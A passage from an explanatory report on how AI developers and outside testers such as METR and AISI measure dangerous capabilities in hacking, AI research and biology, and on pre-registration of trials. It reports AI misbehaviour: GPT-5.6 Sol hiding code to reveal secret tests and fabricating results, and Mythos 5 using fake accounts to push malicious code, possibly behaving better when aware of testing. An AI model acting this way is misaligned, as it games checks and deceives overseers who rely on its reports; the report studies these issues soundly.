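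Evaluators may also have some bargaining power. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. A developer that dropped METR after a harsh report would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement, and people would probably notice. Smaller or newer evaluators have less protection. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators without existing ties to a company had limited access. A government institute is probably better protected, because a developer that shut it out would risk a dispute with the government.

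The trade-off between access and dependence mostly disappears when anyone can download a model. An evaluator can then fine-tune the model, study its internal activity and publish the results without asking anyone. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations, 12 of which it produced in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three, on downloadable Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the developers' involvement. But if an evaluator gets the model only on release day, a finding of danger comes too late to prevent the release.

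## What changes when outsiders test the same models?

If a developer's interest in a low danger score weakens its tests, outsiders who test the same model for the same danger should tend to find it more capable than the developer did. Only a handful of cases allow this comparison. The outsider agreed with the developer in about half of them, though often relying partly on information from the developer.

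### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which AISI also uses to track hacking. A 50% horizon of two hours means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours measure how hard the task is, and the model usually finishes much faster.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

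p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. Those two estimates imply a logistic slope (β) of about 0.82, which gives the model a 69% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour one. The model can therefore sometimes complete tasks much longer than its 50% horizon.

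The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a horizon does not measure biological weapons capability. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

### Low risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR checked for two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and a model that obtains its own computing resources, evades shutdown and runs independently of people. To judge whether OpenAI could reach either within six months, METR projected the trend forward on pessimistic assumptions. The worst case was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR rounded up to 20 hours to allow for other projection methods. It judged that even 20 hours was too short for either danger and concluded that the risk was low.

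It also checked whether its estimate was too low. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and allowing more than 5 million tokens per attempt helped only modestly. Counting the model's cheating as success made the largest difference, but it added only about 40%, while the 20-hour limit was more than seven times the original estimate. Readers can therefore see the safety margin behind the rule-out claim, which developers rarely provide.

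OpenAI's evidence was consistent with METR's results. The benchmark scores it shared showed a mild improvement over GPT-5, and the company told METR it knew of nothing that contradicted METR's main results. But METR's conclusion also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances about elicitation and hidden abilities, so the two assessments weren't fully independent.

An outside tester's results also depend on its choice of tasks and software. When METR (2026) changed its task set and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Before the change, its estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max differed by only 18%. Two honest testers using different tasks could easily disagree by more than the gap between successive models.

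### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

Seven months later, METR couldn't produce a usable number for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its simple ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. The choice of how to score cheating therefore changed the estimate about 24-fold. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust, and its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

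METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model was below the lower High threshold. METR's finding is compatible with that claim but doesn't confirm it, because a model could be above High and below Critical. METR and OpenAI agree more directly about the cheating. R&D World quotes OpenAI's card as acknowledging that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

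### Two sets of hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview

AISI and Anthropic both tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills in the spring of 2026, using different tasks. AISI gave the model ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It finished the whole attack in three attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. It never finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this doesn't show the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck earlier, in the range's ordinary computer network.

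Anthropic's results concern a narrower skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program in 21 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. That figure combines two versions of the test with three trials each. Only one other model on the scoreboard gained full control, in two tasks, and it needed a proprietary scaffold. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in widely used software, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 times for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

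Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos Preview was a large step forward, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. It looks tenfold on ExploitGym, while on The Last Ones the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's average includes progress in unfinished attacks, which ExploitGym doesn't credit. Neither set of results shows that the model could break into a well-defended company. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and Anthropic told the model where to find the flaw and ran ExploitGym with some protections switched off.

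ExploitBench also shows one way for outsiders and a developer to divide the work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built the benchmark, Anthropic ran its own models on it, and the researchers then checked the results and transcripts. This arrangement makes it hard for a developer to misreport a score or pick a convenient test after the fact, and it doesn't require the developer to share an unreleased model.

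Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in AISI's April test. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder adds that Anthropic had supplied this version to its partners. The April result therefore did not show that later versions of Mythos Preview would be unable to complete such an attack.

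### The newest models

For hacking, the closest recent comparison between developer and outside tests involves OpenAI's models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and both Astra models as Critical. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found the same split, as both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run and Sol never did. The match is encouraging but loose, because OpenAI defines Critical in terms of real, hardened systems and Zero Energy is a simulation. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI expects to test other developers' models later, so the newest Claude models have no comparable result yet.

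METR tested four Claude models for AI research ability between June and November, and its conclusions relied less on its own tests as the models improved. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't find an upper limit to its ability. METR relied partly on evidence from Anthropic when it judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

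In September, METR (2026) published an assessment of Mythos 5.1 based mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests, run over ten working days. It also had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5, on which METR (2026) ran five tasks, and it noted that this work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

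All four findings fit Anthropic's view that its models can't yet do its researchers' jobs, but they support it less strongly than four independent measurements would. METR seems to expect measurement to get harder, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these abilities as increasingly difficult to measure.

### Higher and lower outside estimates

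METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about AI research. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for models that could speed up research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

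METR had unusually good access for that review, but readers have little way to check its findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's companion study, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even those who saw everything were unsure what it meant.

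The table sorts the clearest pairs, including some from earlier sections.

| Model and ability | Developer's finding | Outsider's finding | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, AI research | mild improvement on GPT-5 | METR: mild improvement, low risk | same |
| Mythos Preview, hacking | large step forward | AISI: large step forward | same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AI research | below High | METR: below Critical | compatible |
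| GPT-6 Astra, hacking | Critical | AISI: solved its hardest range | same |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, AI research tasks | 0.21 | METR: 0.51 | higher |
| Anthropic's models in July 2026, AI research | low risk | METR: low risk, but warning threshold plausibly crossed | higher |
| GPT-6 Astra, fully hardened targets | working attacks | Irregular: no successful attack | lower |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | level with two-month-old models | CAISI: level with an eight-month-old model | lower |

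The two lower estimates don't count against the idea that developers understate danger. DeepSeek was advertising its model and wanted high scores, and Irregular attacked different targets than OpenAI's experts did. Both higher estimates concern AI research at Anthropic, and the testers behind the older one may have counted attempts differently.

Two higher estimates among eight pairs can't establish a rate for the industry. Developers decide who gets early access, and outsiders seldom repeat the developer's own test, so a difference in results may come from the tasks. None of the eight pairs involves biology.

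### Agreeing with a conclusion without accepting the evidence

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the dangers from its models. One is the chance that a model might act against its developer's wishes when the stakes are high, which researchers call misalignment. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low". The blog post adds that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research, but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests.

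METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

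A model can be safe because it wouldn't try to cause a catastrophe or because it couldn't succeed. As a rough illustration with invented numbers:

risk = chance the model would try × chance it would succeed if it tried

Suppose one assessor puts the chance that a model tries at 1% and the chance that it succeeds if it tries at 10%, while another puts them at 10% and 1%. Both estimate the risk at 0.1% and would endorse the same conclusion. If a later model is certain to succeed when it tries, the first assessor's estimate rises to 1% and the second's to 10%. Anthropic's case depends heavily on the model being unlikely to try, while METR's agreement depends on it being unlikely to succeed, which becomes a weaker reason for reassurance as models become more capable.

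METR's reason also depends on capability tests, so under-elicitation affects it directly. If testers have missed some of what the models can do, the second factor is already larger than it looks. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no new tests and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

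METR had drawn the same distinction before. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is poor, so saying that METR "agreed" or "disagreed" with Anthropic would misdescribe both reviews.

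Developers and outsiders can also agree on what a model did but disagree about why. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests, both Anthropic and AISI found it more aggressive than the other models they tried. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised more often that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the improvement may disappear outside tests.

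### Old models and weak settings in academic tests

Outsiders can also understate a model's ability, even when they have no stake in a low score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that had tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150.

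The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best, which is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same scale. The gap between the median paper's models and the best has been growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers don't say when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about which model they choose, so the median for the other papers could be higher.

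Some papers tested a model that newer ones had already outperformed. Others tested a cheap model when the same company offered a stronger one, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Many also left out the settings. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning mode was on.

Small losses can add up. If nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, each preserve 95% of a model's ability and act independently, the tester sees

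0.95^9 ≈ 63%

of it. At 90% each, the tester sees 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor offer this as a simplification, since real settings interact and a good choice in one can make up for a poor choice in another.

They didn't rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the papers' findings would change with a better model or better settings. The papers also studied ordinary professional skills rather than dangerous ones, but they still work as a rough comparison group. Academics usually have no model to sell and no threshold to stay under, yet many still test in ways likely to miss part of what current AI can do. So a weak test by a developer is not in itself a sign of bias.

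OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also criticizes outside tests, saying that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A developer has an obvious interest in questioning its critics' methods, but the academic evidence partly supports this complaint. An academic researcher's score is therefore not necessarily more accurate than a developer's low danger score.

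### What companies do with outside findings

Outside testing can reduce danger only if somebody acts on the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on such results. It drew on 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

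They then kept only findings that were based on tests, were unfavourable, concerned a model or developer they could identify, and pointed to a hazard that might be serious by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, of which 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

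A company counts as having responded only if it publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the outside finding. General statements about taking safety seriously don't count.

A company could do a lot without meeting that standard. It might fix a flaw quietly to avoid showing attackers where to look, or fix it in the next model without crediting anyone. It might already have known about the problem from its own tests. OpenAI fixed a problem in GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's warning, too late for the period the Belfer Center studied. But if only SecureBio had described that fix, a count under the same rules would have recorded no response.

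The 86% is therefore closer to an upper limit on inaction than an estimate of it. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have ignored 43% of the total, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether half is too high or too low. The figure more directly measures how often the public cannot verify that a company acted on a warning. The public could verify this in 25 of 179 cases.

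Governments rarely made companies act on the findings. According to the Belfer Center, 40 of the 211 findings had some documented influence on policy, and only one led to binding action. The center contrasts this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have formal procedures for making companies respond and checking that they did.

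## Does fixing the analysis in advance change the result?

The Belfer Center set its criteria for significant risk before applying them, which makes it harder to accuse the researchers of picking a definition that produced a high count. Readers of a developer's test results often can't tell whether the developer chose its analysis before it saw the scores.

Medical researchers deal with this problem by pre-registering studies, which means publicly recording the design, main outcome and analysis before anyone knows the results. Pre-commitment is a looser practice of fixing tests or thresholds in advance, with or without a public record. CAISI, for example, chose in advance the benchmarks it ran on DeepSeek's model.

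### How one experiment becomes several findings

Suppose testers give half of their volunteers an AI model and set everyone five tasks. The testers can compare the two groups on each task or on the total. They can include or exclude volunteers who dropped out, and they can compare average scores or the number of people who reached a certain score. These are all reasonable analyses, but they may give different answers, and testers who see the answers before choosing an analysis can pick the one they like.

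If the AI makes no difference and the testers run five independent comparisons at the usual 5% cutoff, the chance that at least one looks significant is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

Someone who hopes to find no danger has better odds. Suppose the AI really does help, and each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting this. The chance that at least one of the five misses it is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Both figures are too high for a real trial, because comparisons that use the same volunteers overlap. But small trials often have much less than an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which makes a reassuring comparison easier to find.

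Pre-registration lets readers check whether researchers reported the comparison they had planned, but it doesn't ensure that the plan was good. A developer could register a trial with ten volunteers, a nearly impossible task and a badly prompted model, follow the plan and find no effect. Registration doesn't guarantee publication either, though it leaves a record that an unpublished trial was planned.

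### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

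Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the rate before 2000. The exact number depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their actual main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin found little support for several other explanations. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo hardly changed, so the later trials weren't testing treatments against noticeably more effective alternatives. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. Researchers publish nearly all trials this large, and hiding failures would have raised the success rate anyway.

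Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less room for new treatments to improve outcomes. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Registration began at the same point for every trial in the sample, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop.

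Deaths offer a rough check, because researchers can't easily redefine them. Five of the earlier trials found a significant fall in deaths, and at most one of the later trials did. A real decline in such findings would suggest a cause other than registration, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The 8% figure also looks low for large trials in general. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review of 120 very large medical trials, 33 (just over a quarter) found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

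So registration probably explains some of the drop. Oostrom's finding that the sponsor's advantage in psychiatric drug trials shrank after journals required registration supports this. In medicine, registration stops researchers from choosing an analysis that makes a failed drug look effective. But in a danger test, a company that wants to release a model may welcome a finding of "no significant effect", so a rule that only made positive findings rarer would produce more reassuring reports. The plan also has to prevent developers from choosing an analysis that hides an effect.

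### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a registered trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

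Nobody taught the participants any laboratory methods. They received a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three.

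The table gives the share of each group that succeeded, from Active Site's summary and the full paper.

| Task | With AI (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82 | 78 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2 | 6.6 |

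The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Growing cells comes closest. Its P value of 0.059 means a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would appear about 6% of the time if AI made no difference.

Hong and colleagues led with the main outcome they had registered, although they also reported results that could have made a more alarming headline. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of the internet group, a significant difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made clear that they had built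 this model after seeing the data.

Active Site registered the design before the participants started, and the detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun but before the analysts knew who was in which group. It replaced the statistical test it had first chosen with one that works with small numbers, because so few people succeeded. After the laboratory work was over, it also cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, because it had supplied too little DNA for the original target to be realistic.

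Lowering a threshold after the work is done is normally a warning sign, but the people who made this change still didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't pick a level that suited one group. Hong and colleagues also disclosed the change. Keeping the analysts blind probably did as much to protect the result as the registration did.

Registration doesn't make a trial independent of industry. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, co-funded the work, and the funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it. The forum also had a seat on the advisory board, which approved publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the design and operations. Registration limits what a sponsor can do to the analysis later, but a sponsor can still influence the choice of tasks before registration.

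The trial's main weakness is that so few people succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result rules out a very large benefit from AI but little else, because the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI could have cut a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

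### Forecasts made before the results

Active Site also arranged for outsiders to predict the outcome. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. The people with strong forecasting records came closest, at 16% and 8%, but they too expected AI to help much more than it did.

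Because these predictions were on record, nobody could say afterwards that the result had been obvious. The forecasters had also stated how different results would change their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. When 65 of them learned the actual result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. A developer could similarly state, before a trial, which safeguards each possible result would require.

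### OpenAI's 100 participants

Developers' own uplift trials have mostly tested written plans. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the GPT-4 study that Chan criticised for splitting one question into five. The study recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave GPT-4 to half of each group. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The students had the ordinary version of GPT-4 and spent some time trying to get around its refusals, which may have reduced their gain.

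OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction for multiple tests. The correction made a real effect much easier to miss. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% cutoff has only about a 56% chance at the 1% cutoff that Chan describes. OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm, and that many standard methods guard mainly against false alarms.

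Marcus, in *When looked at carefully*, called the correction inappropriate, though he guessed that OpenAI had made an honest mistake. Some of his own arguments depend on choices he made after seeing the data. He points out that on one of the five tasks, four of 25 experts reached a high score with GPT-4 and only one of 25 without it. A gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour would arise by chance about 17% of the time. He also compares the experts' better results with GPT-4 on all five tasks to getting five tails in five coin flips, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results, unlike coin flips, aren't independent.

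Marcus ends with a better suggestion, to repeat the study with more experts and a single pre-registered test. OpenAI would have had to report a significant effect if it had registered one test of total accuracy, but it could still have reported none if it had registered five tests with the correction. Critics could then have called the plan bad, but they couldn't have suspected OpenAI of choosing it to suit the results. OpenAI's report mentions no registration. The dispute led Walsh (2024) to ask whether researchers should look beyond statistical significance in such experiments.

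### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic's trials have been smaller. In 2025, Anthropic described several in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one of these trials had groups of 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded it. The indicator lists no such trial for six other developers.

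Small trials run by a developer can still produce results the developer doesn't want. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found notable uplift in its trials, and that this contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

In 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview by asking biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had up to 16 hours. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and counted how many of 18 critical failures it contained, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the points, and the six who had only the internet averaged 37%, a significant difference.

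Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability in this trial was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, so the model fell well short. The trial could therefore be summarized as showing that the model helped biologists a great deal or that it missed the benchmark, and Anthropic reported both. In its account of the trial, Anthropic doesn't mention a registration or say when it set the benchmark, so readers can't tell whether it chose 1.8 before it had the results.

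Some of Anthropic's other benchmarks leave more room for judgement. In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if graders had judged one plan both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, and if the results were "distinguishable from prior model generations". People could reasonably disagree about whether a set of plans met these criteria. The benchmark for the model's expert red teaming was numerical. At least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had to give the model the top grade for uplift, and none did.

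A developer can also reinterpret a threshold. Anthropic's higher threshold for biology applies to a model that can "significantly help" capable groups cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic admits that on a very literal reading the model already gives such groups significant help, by making them more productive in general. It says that this isn't the risk the threshold is meant to cover, and that it will probably revise the wording. The argument is fair, since many older models would also meet the threshold on the literal reading, but Anthropic settled what the threshold meant after it had tested the model. Anthropic again concluded that the later Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

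### Did registration make the difference?

Active Site's registered trial found no significant benefit on its main outcome, while Anthropic's trial, with no registration mentioned, found a large benefit. This resembles the pattern in the heart trials, but the two studies also differ in almost every other way.

| Trial | People | Task | AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 153 novices | laboratory work, eight weeks | mid-2025 | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
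| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | written answers, up to 5 hours | GPT-4 | accuracy up 0.88 points for experts, 0.25 for students |
| Anthropic | 18 biologists with doctorates | written protocol, up to 16 hours | Mythos Preview | 0.64 of the marks with AI, 0.37 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | questions and computer tasks, up to 13 hours | mostly mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

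The type of task seems to explain the difference in results better than registration does. Zhang and colleagues tested novices using models about as old as Active Site's and found a very large benefit, but their participants answered biology questions and solved problems on a computer, while Active Site's participants had to keep cells alive. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something with your hands. The AI models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, mistakes a novice may not notice.

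The type of outcome also affects the result. Anthropic gave partial marks, so a somewhat better protocol raised the score, while Active Site's main outcome required success on three hard tasks in a row. Active Site saw more signs of a benefit when it looked at single steps. Researchers would need many similar trials, some registered and some not, to isolate the effect of registration, and developers have run far too few.

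### Why developers can't simply copy the medical model

A trial like Active Site's takes longer than a release schedule allows. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models launched during the eight weeks of the trial and its preparation, making the models being tested out of date. Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of the LAB-Bench question set at $2.9 million.

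METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests that developers run on every model can be trusted. If a trial reveals a danger, the developer can tighten the safeguards, provided it still controls the model.

Models also change during testing. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview trials on an earlier version of the model, because the trials took too long to leave until the final version was ready, and used automated tests to check that the two versions had similar abilities. Active Site gave its participants new models as the three companies released them. A plan can allow for this by specifying a rule for which models to include, such as "every model these companies release during the trial", instead of naming a particular model.

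Publishing a plan in advance is also harder in biology, because the details could help an attacker. OpenAI withheld most of its tasks and its marking scheme for this reason. A developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word, and show the plan to a trusted outsider later. The developer would have to register only one plan for each test, because otherwise it could publish several hashes and reveal whichever plan suited the results.

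### What a developer could fix before testing

Even without a full trial, a developer could write down before testing which score on each test would count as crossing a threshold. Safety frameworks already describe the thresholds in words, but readers also need the numbers. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on one virology task, which Anthropic counted as above its benchmark of 0.80. With so small a margin, a company that set its benchmark after seeing the score could easily have chosen 0.85 instead.

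Reusing old tests is another way to commit in public. Anthropic ran several automated biology tests on Mythos Preview in the form earlier system cards had described, so it couldn't have designed them around the new model's weaknesses. But it also dropped tests an earlier model had saturated, and two others it considered outdated or flawed. A plan published in advance would show which tests a developer had dropped before seeing the new model's results.

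Token budgets need more care, since a developer can fix a budget in advance that is too small. Anthropic allowed its models one million tokens for an RNA sequence design task. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that the people who did the same task had 2 to 10 times the resources of Mythos 5.1. It recommends a larger budget or a curve that shows how the score rises with more tokens.

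A plan that forbids any change after testing starts could even make elicitation worse, because it would prevent testers from improving their prompts by studying the model's failures, as Anthropic does. A plan for a dangerous capability evaluation should therefore set a minimum elicitation effort and let testers do more, provided they develop the improvements on separate practice tasks and report every change.

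The plan should also include a rule for when testing stops. Suppose a model succeeds 25% of the time and the threshold is 20%. A tester who always makes 20 attempts will get a score below the threshold about 23% of the time. A tester who checks the score after ten attempts, stops if it is below 20%, and otherwise makes ten more will get a score below the threshold about 33% of the time. Neither tester has misreported anything, but without a plan, a reader who sees ten attempts can't tell whether the tester meant to make 20.

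Testers sometimes have a good reason to stop early. Zhang and colleagues cut short one of their eight question sets after a few participants found the questions online. The researchers who collected the data didn't see the results until collection was complete, so the scores couldn't have influenced their decision to stop.

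## What must a report disclose for outsiders to check it?

Readers can tell whether a developer kept to its plan only if the report describes the test in detail. They can't infer most of the choices that affect a score, such as the scaffold or the token budget, from the score alone.

### Nine things a reader needs

Suppose a developer announces that its new model isn't yet dangerous at hacking because it solved only 9 of 50 difficult tasks (18%). The table shows, with invented details, what else a complete report would contain.

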